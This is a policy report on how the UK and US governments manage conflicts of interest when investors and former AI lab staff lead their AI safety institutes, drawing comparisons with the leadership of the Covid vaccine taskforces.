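# Industry insiders at the head of government AI safety bodies: how conflicts of interest are managed

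## The bodies, the posts and what counts as a conflict of interest

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test the most capable AI systems and advise ministers on the dangers. Few people outside the AI companies know how to do this work, so governments have often asked investors, company founders and former laboratory researchers to lead it. In this report, an industry insider is someone who owns part of, works for, invests in or recently left a company in the field the public body deals with. Insiders bring knowledge and contacts, but they may also have a conflict of interest, which is a private interest that could sway their public decisions. The main cases so far are British and American.

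### What AISI and CAISI do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in June 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic. It had an initial £100 million of public money, and AI companies promised it early or priority access to their models, according to the government press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. As technology secretary, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee in writing that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other programmes.

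The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The staff test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments, publish research, and award grants from a fund of more than £15 million. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

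The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official mission statement from NIST. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards.

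According to NIST (2026), some of those agreements are memoranda that give CAISI privileged access to models before and after deployment. The laboratories also set aside their terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the safeguards. CAISI gives the laboratories its evaluation results in confidence, but by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

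Both bodies rely largely on companies' consent, which makes a well-connected leader valuable. When the British government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's first chair, it cited his "connections across the AI sector" among his qualifications. But the leaders of these bodies also help decide which models to test, which findings to publish and what to tell ministers. Test results could delay a company's product or reassure its investors.

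### How the posts differ

The chair's power is mostly strategic. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and ministers gave the taskforce "delegated authority" so that it could make decisions quickly. While chair, he was also a general partner at Plural, the venture capital fund he had founded. The government's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists both roles.

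A director runs the organisation. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes the director's job as covering management, oversight and coordination with the rest of government. The chief technology officer leads the technical programmes, which include research, guidance and model evaluations. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety in April 2024. His job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Neither announcement included a chair.

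An outside adviser commands no staff and runs no tests, but can have considerable power through access to the person who decides. One person can also have both this access and operational power. In August 2025 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She was to report to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser*, 2025).

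These differences affect where a private interest could do damage. A chair's shareholding might influence the choice of priorities or suppliers, but other officials can at least see and question that choice. Advice given in private may leave almost no record. Non-specialists would find bias in the design of a test much harder to spot than bias in a chair's decisions, so the technical posts deserve as much scrutiny as the more visible ones.

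### Who has led each body

Britain has placed industry insiders at the top of its institute more readily than the United States has. Besides Hogarth, they include Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026. He is a company founder who has invested in over a hundred start-ups, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser and led the work to establish AISI. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the institute. However, the two directors before de Zoete came from public service. Oliver Ilott came from the Prime Minister's private office, and Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported.

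American directors have come from government, a research nonprofit and a university, except for Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who lasted days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. According to the Washington Post, as relayed in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

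| Body | Leader and post | Dates | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Ian Hogarth, chair | From June 2023; published term ended 9 December 2025 | Founder of the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural |
| AISI | Oliver Ilott, founding director | Until autumn 2025 | Civil service |
| AISI | Adam Beaumont, interim director | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ |
| AISI | Henry de Zoete, director | From August 2026 | Start-up founder and investor; government AI adviser |
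| AISI | Jade Leung, chief technology officer, then vice-chair | Move announced 23 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| CAISI | Elizabeth Kelly, director | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House National Economic Council |
| CAISI | Collin Burns, chosen as director | April 2026, for days | Anthropic; earlier OpenAI |
| CAISI | Chris Fall, director | April to July 2026 | MITRE, a research nonprofit; earlier the Energy Department |
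| CAISI | Arvind Raman, acting director | From July 2026 | Director of NIST; former engineering dean at Purdue University |

It is harder to establish who led the US body between Kelly's departure and April 2026. In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced its work to NIST's advisory committee with slides that listed no director. In Britain, Ilott now heads an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This body is separate from the 2023 taskforce, despite the similar name.

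Who chairs AISI today is unclear. The register lists three consecutive terms for Hogarth, the last ending on 9 December 2025, but the institute's website still described him as chair in June 2026. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office's September announcement, named no chair, and the government does not appear to have published either an extension or a successor. Hogarth may have stayed on under an unannounced arrangement, or the website may have been out of date. This matters because the register ties his promise to stay out of certain investment decisions to his time as chair. Without a published end date or extension, an outsider cannot tell whether that promise still binds him. Day-to-day leadership is clearer, since de Zoete and the chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, signed the institute's letter to the Prime Minister in November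 2026 as its directors.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

Under the government's notes on Hogarth's appointment, he and his department had to identify "actual, potential or perceived" interests that might conflict with his duties.

An actual conflict exists when an official's private interest already bears on their public work. A chair who owns shares in Anthropic while the institute tests Anthropic's models has an actual conflict, even if the shares never affect a decision. Hogarth held shares in Anthropic when he was appointed, and agreed to sell them.

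A potential conflict depends on something that has not happened yet. For example, a director might own part of a company that makes hospital scheduling software, which AISI has no reason to test. If the company starts to train a frontier model or bids for one of the institute's contracts, the holding becomes an actual conflict without the director doing anything, so a single check at appointment is not enough. In 2023 the government promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed.

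A perceived conflict exists when a reasonable outsider could suspect bias, even if there is none. For example, a former OpenAI researcher with no remaining stake in the company might approve a favourable report on an OpenAI model. Even if the report is entirely right, a rival laboratory or a member of Parliament has grounds to wonder whether it was biased, and a testing body is much less useful when people doubt its findings.

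### Where conflicts come from

Money is the easiest source of conflict to see. An official may hold shares directly or through a fund, and can declare them and usually sell them. The British code of conduct for board members also covers the interests of close family. Hogarth's entry, for example, mentions his spouse's investments, which the department judged to be outside the institute's scope.

A current outside job is more awkward, since it brings a salary, duties to an employer and a reason to care about what the employer would like to know. The sharpest recent example comes from a neighbouring body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while intending to keep the chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a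 clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Among other things, she asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two roles, a risk that selling shares would not reduce.

Officials cannot remove loyalty to a former employer by selling assets. Years at a laboratory leave them with friendships, assumptions about which risks are serious, and sometimes a grudge, so they could be biased against the old employer as easily as for it. Loyalty is also the hardest source of conflict to separate from expertise. Christiano's experience at OpenAI, for example, was part of what qualified him to design the tests. People can also accuse an official of loyalty for other reasons. MeriTalk noted that when Burns was removed, the administration was in a legal battle with Anthropic over military uses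 of its models.

The hope of a future job may be the hardest conflict of interest to manage, because there is often nothing to declare. An official who expects to apply to a laboratory next year has a reason to avoid offending it now, and may barely admit this to himself. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Clifford had left his post as the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of July 2025. Onwurah's letter about his Anthropic role came a little over a year later. This sequence illustrates how quickly someone can move from government to a laboratory, but it is not evidence that the prospect affected his advice.

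### The available responses

Any measure that a department and an official agree to reduce a conflict is a mitigation. From mildest to strongest, the options are:

1. Declare the interest, so that colleagues and perhaps the public know about it. The official keeps both the interest and the full powers of the post.
2. Recuse, which means taking no part in a discussion or decision that touches the interest.
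3. Wall off information, by keeping sensitive papers from the official or forbidding the official to pass them to outside interests.
4. Freeze holdings, so that the official cannot trade on what he or she learns. The shares can still rise or fall with the body's decisions.
5. Sell or give up the interest, known as divestment.
6. Refuse the appointment, or end it, when nothing milder will do.

The order is rough, and departments often combine several measures. Hogarth's terms included asset sales, recusal from certain purchasing decisions and a ban on sharing non-public information. A milder measure is not always less disruptive for the public body. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a technology chief who had to recuse from everything concerning one of them would miss a large part of the job, whereas selling the shares might not disrupt the body's work at all. The choice of measure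 also depends heavily on the source of the conflict. Selling shares removes a financial interest but does not address an old friendship, and the hope of a future job calls for rules that apply after the official has left.

Onwurah asked the minister whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal and would require a change of role. If a government cannot answer that, it has in effect ruled out a change of role as a way to manage conflicts.

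In the United States, a waiver is written permission for an official to take part in a matter despite having a financial interest in it. The official keeps that interest and still helps make the decision, so a waiver permits the conflict instead of removing it.

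## How the vaccine taskforces were led from outside government

In its June 2023 press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the British government promised the AI taskforce "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that had bought the country's Covid vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in biotechnology, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020. The United States ran a similar programme, Operation Warp Speed, whose chief adviser was Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK. Both Bingham and Slaoui kept some financial ties to the drug industry while in post.

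### Bingham's appointment

The taskforce was the idea of Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. By March 2020 he was worried that an overstretched health department was giving vaccines too little attention, according to *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (2025). Jones, a civil servant, helped to set up the taskforce in the business department, which had stronger links with life sciences companies. Vallance also assembled an advisory board from industry and universities, and Bingham joined it in April.

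On 5 May Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked Bingham on the Prime Minister's behalf to chair a revised taskforce led by industry experts. She was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a firm that creates and funds biotech companies. She accepted the next day, with conditions. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) lists them as a direct reporting line to the Prime Minister, a base in the business department with rapid decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all communications in advance.

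The post was unpaid and the government held no open competition for it. Bingham understood that officials had gone through a broad list of names and that Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, had largely made the choice. She had been at university with Johnson and had a distant family connection to him, though she says they were not very close. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister at the time. She had also known Vallance since 2006, when he worked at GSK. SV later built two companies from GSK's assets with his support, and GSK helped found a dementia fund that SV manages.

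Bingham's record in biotechnology is an obvious reason for choosing her, but an open competition would have made it easier to show that she was chosen for it. The business relationship with GSK also matters because GSK and its partner Sanofi were among the companies that later negotiated with the taskforce. A check only for shares in vaccine companies would have missed a relationship like this.

Bingham's term was set at six months because of her other job. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 21 January 2025 that SV had just raised a new fund in which she was a "key person", and that its investors could suspend the fund if she stayed away. The short term protected her firm and meant that she would be back in biotech investment within the year. She and the government later extended it by a month, to December 2020.

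### Who approved the spending

Bingham wanted to report to the Prime Minister because the business and health departments were at odds and she expected ministers and officials to interfere, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 4 Public Hearing on 21 January 2025* records. She later called this reporting line "worth its weight in gold", although she had little contact with Johnson. She spoke to the business secretary, Alok Sharma, most weekends. As chair, she was not accountable to either department, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). The taskforce as a whole was less independent. Jones stresses that it reported to ministers from the outset, and Sharma answered to Parliament for its work and money.

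Industry insiders played a large part in choosing the vaccines. In April 2020 about 190 were in development worldwide. The business department dropped those that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It cut these to 23 based on the immune response they might produce and whether the company could deliver, then prioritised 12 for detailed checks. Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy, recruited the team that did these checks and recommended what to buy. He was chief executive of a drug discovery company, C4X Discovery, according to the UK Government's announcement of his appointment, and Bingham had previously backed him as head of two of her own companies. The steering group also included Steve Bates, who ran the BioIndustry Association, the industry's trade body.

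None of these people could commit public money. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the steering group made recommendations and had no spending authority. Each proposal needed a full business case and an assessment by the department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending. By late 2020 a panel of senior officials considered investments of up to £150 million. Larger ones went to the department's investment committee and then to four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The Treasury's member was the Chief Secretary, not Bingham's husband. By 8 December the ministers had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

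The government gained speed by shortening these steps. The investment committee took seven to nine days over the taskforce's proposals instead of the usual four weeks. In September 2020 the Treasury raised the limit on what the department could spend on a single investment without Treasury approval from £70 million to £150 million. The extra authority went to the department and its officials, and Bingham had none of her own. The 2023 press release is unclear about this because it says the AI taskforce's chair will have the "same" delegated authority.

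By December 2020 the department had signed five contracts, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It expected to spend £6.2 billion in all on buying vaccines and building capacity to make them.

The National Audit Office found weaknesses in this system. The checks on individual vaccines did not use a common scoring method, which made it harder to compare how the department had selected each one. Officials replied that ministers had to decide on a rolling basis, as information arrived. That is a fair answer in a pandemic, but ministers deciding this way would have struggled to spot a recommendation that favoured one company. The civil servant responsible for the taskforce's performance started in June, but the department did not settle the details of that job until November, after signing at least four of the five contracts by the end of October.

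### Bingham's interests and the agreed mitigations

Before the government confirmed Bingham's appointment, a health department official examined her work with companies and SV funds, and the Cabinet Office signed off the result. She also filled in a detailed declaration for the business department and updated it while in post. Bingham, who is not a neutral judge of the process, describes it as "thorough and impressive".

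Bingham and SV took several steps to limit her conflicts of interest. She left the board of Alchemab, a biotech company in which SV had invested, and an Oxford University committee on spin-out companies, partly to free up time. SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid vaccine companies while she was at the taskforce. International Biotechnology Trust, a stock exchange-listed trust that SV managed, stopped trading vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left the taskforce.

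The freeze meant that the trust's shareholders, who had no say in it, bore part of the cost of Bingham's unpaid public service. Investors judged the trust against an index of biotech shares, which vaccine companies pushed up sharply in 2020 and 2021. The trust could not keep pace because it could not adjust its holdings. An investor in a similar position today would have to ask whether their firm's clients would accept such a cost, and for how long.

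Bingham remained a partner at SV throughout. The measures limited what SV could trade and what she could influence, but she kept her stake in the firm's success. She points out that she had never invested in preventive vaccines, so the overlap between SV's business and the taskforce's main purchases was small.

By December 2020, 38 people across the taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest, according to the National Audit Office. The taskforce then had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service. The department told the auditors that its personnel staff and the taskforce's programme office shared a register of conflicts every week. Bingham says that, as far as she knew, everyone went through the same review and nobody was involved with a Covid vaccine company. That is consistent with the auditors' count if the 38 had interests elsewhere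 in the industry, but the auditors did not break down the total.

### What critics and official bodies found

The most awkward criticism concerned antibodies. The mitigations covered vaccine companies, but the taskforce was also responsible for antibody treatments. Bingham had argued that it should keep this role to help people whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine. In November 2020 The London Economic relayed a report in The Times that SV held shares in Alchemab and Adimab, which were both working on antibodies against Covid. Bingham had reportedly declared that SV did not invest in companies related to work on the Covid vaccine. She made the declaration voluntarily, because the transparency rules did not bind her as an outside appointee.

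The business department replied that she had resigned from Alchemab and "stepped away" from her role at SV before starting, so she had no knowledge of or influence over either company's operations. But Goodwin, who wrote the article, noted that she was still a partner at SV. In a July press release, she had said it was the "perfect time" to launch a new SV fund, which invested in Alchemab. In its reply, the department did not say whether she could profit from the companies.

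There is no evidence that Bingham steered money to either company, and neither was among the five suppliers with contracts by December 2020. The Treasury also turned down the department's request for £300 million to make antibody treatments. But the agreed restriction should have covered everything the taskforce might buy, and by Bingham's own account it covered only vaccines.

Pharmafile's *Head of UK vaccine taskforce grilled over government investment* (2020) reported that an SV fund was due to receive £49 million of government money, and that Labour politicians wanted to know what "stepped away" meant. A ban on buying vaccine shares did not address this separate problem, because the state was investing in the chair's firm.

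Bingham also faced questions about showing the audience at a $200-a-head event a detailed list of the vaccines the government was watching. The government said that everything on the list was already public. Pharmafile reported that Rachel Reeves, then an opposition spokeswoman, asked whom Bingham was accountable to and which code of conduct applied to her. The second question seems to have had no good answer, since Bingham later told the inquiry that, apart from the rules on conflicts of interest, she could not recall anyone telling her of a code she had to follow.

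The Public Accounts Committee questioned Bingham in January 2021, after she had left, alongside the permanent secretary of the business department (*Oral evidence*, 2021). Campaigners also challenged her appointment in the High Court, in a case that included Dido Harding's appointment to run the Covid testing programme. The judges ruled that the challenge to Bingham's appointment was out of time (Local Government Lawyer, *Health Secretary breached public sector equality duty when making senior appointments*), so they did not decide whether her appointment was lawful.

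The judges did rule on the later appointments of Harding to a public health institute and Mike Coupe to the testing programme. They found that the selection process had breached equality law but rejected a claim of apparent bias. They also dismissed arguments about the lack of open recruitment, according to Civil Service World's *High Court declares Dido Harding appointment unlawful*. The ruling gives ministers some room to appoint outsiders quickly, but it does not establish that Bingham's conflicts were well managed.

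The Covid inquiry published its findings on vaccines in April 2026, in the *Module 4 Report* by its chair, Heather Hallett. In her accompanying *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she praises the taskforce's "excellent work" and says that future pandemic plans should include taskforces of this kind. The statement does not mention conflicts of interest. At the hearing, the inquiry's lawyer had called the process that Bingham went through "quite a robust" one and moved on after two questions. The taskforce deserves the praise for how it bought vaccines, but the praise tells us little about whether the conflict-of-interest mitigations worked.

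### Slaoui and Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Slaoui's appointment on 15 May 2020, a day before the British government announced Bingham's. Operation Warp Speed was a joint programme of the US health and defence departments that paid companies to develop, test and manufacture vaccines. Slaoui had spent about three decades at GSK and sat on the board of Moderna, which already had a federal grant of up to $483 million for its Covid vaccine. He left Moderna's board to take the job.

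Slaoui worked as a contractor, for a fee of one dollar, so the disclosure and conflict rules for federal employees did not apply to him in the usual way. He held options on Moderna shares worth more than $10 million, and their value rose to about $12 million within days, when the company announced early trial results. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a huge conflict of interest and told him to sell. He agreed to sell and to give cancer research the gain since his appointment.

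Slaoui kept about $10 million of GSK shares. He said they were his retirement savings and he would not have taken the job if forced to sell them. He promised to donate any increase in their value during his time in the post. At the end of July 2020 the government agreed to pay Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion for their joint vaccine. The campaign group Public Citizen complained to the health department's inspector general that Slaoui was doing a government official's job and should follow the ethics rules for officials.

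Treating the two holdings differently made some sense. Moderna was a small company whose value depended heavily on its Covid vaccine, whereas GSK was one of the largest drug companies, and a single contract would barely move its share price. But the promise to donate covered only gains. Slaoui would have borne the loss if GSK's shares had fallen, so he still had a personal reason to want the company to do well. The promise also didn't address his loyalty to GSK, built over three decades.

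Britain let Bingham keep her partnership but restricted what her firm could do, while the United States made Slaoui give up the more sensitive of his two holdings and let him keep the other. Both insiders had a strong negotiating position because the governments needed someone within days and had few alternatives. Officials who want stricter terms would do well to settle them before approaching a candidate.

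### What an AI safety body can copy

Bingham told the inquiry that the government had called many new initiatives "VTF-like" though they lacked what had made the original succeed, but she did not name the AI taskforce among them. Three features of the vaccine model still seem useful for an AI safety body, though each needs some adjustment.

Direct access to the Prime Minister is the simplest part of the vaccine model to copy, and Ian Hogarth also had it as the AI taskforce's first chair. It can stop departments from blocking or diluting a warning. It also lets an industry insider bypass officials who might question their advice, so the vaccine model paired the outside leader with a civil servant. Bingham chose the industry experts, while Nick Elliott, a director general picked by the head of the civil service, built the Whitehall team and ensured everything was legally and procedurally correct.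 AISI had a similar pairing when Hogarth was chair and the civil servant Oliver Ilott was director. The current director, Henry de Zoete, is a start-up investor, so the institute needs to find that check elsewhere.

Bingham's short term would be harder to reproduce in an AI safety body. She served for seven months, and her firm's trust could operate under a freeze that lasted until the end of 2021. Hogarth's published terms ran for two and a half years, and few investment funds could stay out of AI for that long and keep their clients. This is a good reason to prefer divestment over a freeze, and Hogarth agreed to divest his holdings in AI developers. Short terms can also harm the public body. Bingham says that civil servants removed the industry experts after she left, and that her successor, Dix, resigned because he lacked her authority. An AI safety body that changed its leaders every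 six months would lose knowledge each time and regularly send people back to the laboratories.

Separate approval of spending would also work well for AISI's research grants and service contracts, which officials with no stake in the recipients can review much as the vaccine panels did. But AISI's most sensitive decisions are about which dangers to test for, how rigorously to test a model and how to word the results. Ministers are poorly placed to judge whether a test was too easy, though they could judge whether £300 million was too much for a vaccine. The equivalent safeguard would be a technical reviewer with no ties to the laboratory concerned, but such people are scarce.

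### Where the comparison fails

The greatest difference is that the vaccine taskforces decided what to buy, but clinical trials and regulators determined whether it worked. Hallett found that Britain's vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and regulatory approval before people received them. If Bingham had favoured a poor vaccine, her preference could not have made it pass, but the government could have lost a lot of money. It had agreed to pay £914 million in advance under the first five contracts, and only one of them promised a full refund if the vaccine failed.

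Slaoui owned shares in GSK, but this did not let him alter the trial data for its vaccine. The vaccine, which GSK developed with Sanofi, fell behind in December 2020 after it produced a weak immune response in older people.

An AI safety body's role is much closer to that of a vaccine trial than to that of a taskforce. It designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results, so a leader's bias could enter at each stage. Trial results would probably have exposed a biased vaccine choice within months, but a danger that an AI test missed might go unnoticed until someone was harmed. AISI is not a regulator and cannot approve or ban a model, which limits the direct damage a biased leader could do. Its American counterpart also tests leading models but had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, so outsiders have more difficulty checking AISI's newer findings against a second set of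 tests.

The vaccine taskforces also had a definite task. Bingham set seven goals for 2020, each with a page of measurable targets, and anyone could later check the results by counting doses. The government announced in June 2022 that the taskforce would close and passed its work to permanent bodies. An AI safety body has no similar end point, because AI companies continually release new models. Conflicts of interest that a government might tolerate for one emergency therefore become permanent, and each new model or investment can create another conflict.

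Even the vaccine model's supporters do not want to rely on emergency recruitment. Hallett recommended an expert pharmaceutical panel to oversee preparations for the next pandemic. Bingham said that she would not return to her old job and that the government "shouldn't be scrambling" for outsiders (Markson, 2022, *Government 'shouldn’t be scrambling' for external hires, Kate Bingham says*). She wanted the state to recruit more scientific and commercial experts of its own. AISI, with its large technical staff, is closer to that aim than the Vaccine Taskforce was, which should make it easier over time to find a leader who does not come straight from the industry.

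AI also offers governments far less choice than biotechnology does. Biotechnology is large enough that Britain could find an expert who had never invested in preventive vaccines, and it could choose among some 190 candidate vaccines. Few companies build frontier AI models, and many of the best-qualified experts have worked for one. Slaoui is therefore the closer precedent. He had been a director of one supplier and a senior executive at another, much as a former AI lab researcher may have to test a former employer's models. British ministers cited Bingham's taskforce as their model, but AISI was more likely to face the conflict that the American programme had already faced.

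A buyer and a tester also need different relationships with companies. Bingham thought the taskforce succeeded because it worked with drug companies as a partner, and she complained that the government later became an "adversary". Her main example was its decision to cancel a contract with the vaccine maker Valneva three weeks before the trial results. A buyer gains from partnership because both sides want the product to succeed. A safety tester also needs companies to cooperate, but it has to be willing to report that a partner's product is dangerous, and the connections that made Bingham good at her job could make that harder.

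## Deciding whether an industry insider should hold the post

Departments appointing the head of an AI safety body usually have more time than the vaccine taskforces had to consider whether that person should come from industry. The answer depends on what an insider adds, who else could do the job, and how much private ties change people's judgement.

### The case for insiders

The companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge of how those models behave. Testing the models also takes skill and judgement. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team, the staff who attack a model's safeguards, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A director who has never done such work must rely on others to judge whether six hours is reassuring or alarming.

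An insider may also find it easier to get access to models, which AISI has no legal power to demand. The institute's record suggests that insiders are useful near the top, though not necessarily in the top job. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI's interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence service, but Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, and Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, were also near the top.

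Government AI safety bodies also have to work quickly. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after the model's announcement. A leader who needs six months to learn the field will miss several new models.

The last argument is about recruitment. The government cannot compete with AI companies on pay. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A package of $2 million a year would be about ten times the staff maximum, though the comparison is rough because such packages often include shares and may cover several years. The director's range also starts £45,000 below the staff maximum, so a new director could earn less than some researchers.

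A body that pays poorly has to attract people with interesting work and good colleagues, and a respected insider can persuade former colleagues to join. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its low salaries. They do not say how much its leaders' backgrounds contributed, which would be hard to measure.

The government's low pay also tends to favour candidates with conflicts of interest. The job is easiest to accept for people who are already rich, often because they own shares in technology companies, and for people who expect to return to a high salary. Some AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Doubling the top of the director's pay range would add about 0.25 per cent to AISI's £66 million annual budget. The salary would still be lower than what the laboratories pay, but it might attract good candidates who are not rich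 and do not plan to return to industry.

### The case against insiders

The most serious objection to appointing an insider is that even an honest one could be biased without noticing. Safety tests often give ambiguous results. A model might refuse a dangerous request 99 times and then give half an answer, and someone has to decide whether to call that a failure. A director with money or friends in the company could lean towards the more lenient reading. Nobody, including the director, could tell afterwards how much those ties had influenced the decision, so even a sincere denial is weak evidence.

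People from the same few companies may also share assumptions. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on expert committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats this problem separately from financial conflicts and uses the term "intellectual bias" for being too convinced of something beforehand. Former AI laboratory staff might all believe, for example, that thorough testing makes it acceptable to release a very capable model. They could be right, but a body led entirely by such people is unlikely to question that belief. Intelligence officials and academics have assumptions of their own, so this is a better argument for mixing backgrounds than for excluding insiders.

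Commercial secrets are a more practical worry. AISI's staff see models before release and learn how to get past their safeguards. They don't receive information about how companies train the leading models, which limits what could leak, but an investor could profit from knowing that a laboratory had failed a test and might delay a launch. This risk weakens the argument about access, because laboratories may be less willing to share their models if the insider is close to a rival.

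Public trust is also at stake, because a test result signed by someone who recently worked for the company may look like the company's own assessment. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as Prime Minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that AI will not spread through the British economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It lists the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among the gaps in British regulation.

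Governments sometimes act on appearance alone. In April 2025 the head of the FDA announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, and mentioned low public trust. These representatives had no vote on at least the FDA's two opioid committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

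### Leaders from other backgrounds

Both AISI and CAISI have had leaders from outside the industry. AISI's founding director, the civil servant Oliver Ilott, had worked on Brexit and on the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Someone with this background knows how to get a decision through government and probably owns nothing that the institute's work could affect, but needs technical colleagues to judge whether a test was any good.

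Beaumont came closer to combining expertise with independence. According to his official biography, *Interim Director*, he had led an AI research laboratory and worked with companies on security. Transformer reported that he had been in government since 2007. The intelligence agencies seem the best source of leaders who understand the technology and own no shares in AI laboratories, but the agencies have interests of their own. An agency might prefer to keep a software flaw secret and use it, while a safety institute would normally want the company to fix it.

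CAISI's leaders have included a government scientist, Chris Fall, and an academic, Arvind Raman. Collin Burns's appointment ended within days because he had recently worked at Anthropic, a problem neither Fall nor Raman had. But Fall resigned after about three months, so choosing a leader from outside the industry does not guarantee stability.

Academics and nonprofit researchers can have industry ties too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members whose organisations receive money from drug companies. A professor whose research group depends on an AI laboratory's grants or free computing time would have a similar tie, which a department would miss if it asked only about shares and salaries.

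A department can also split the job between an insider and an independent person, so that when one has to stay out of a decision, a colleague of equal rank can take it. The June 2026 advert described AISI's director and chief research officer as "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff. The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer on scientific direction and technical capability. They would share responsibility for strategy, delivery and reputation.

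The current leaders, Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, have somewhat different titles. Besides his career in start-ups, de Zoete was an adviser to the education secretary and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. Burnikell is an official who headed safety in the original taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*. If Burnikell has the final say on testing, he could provide much of the independent check that an investor-director needs. The check is weaker if the two decide everything together, because de Zoete's interests could affect any joint decision.

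### The European rule on independence

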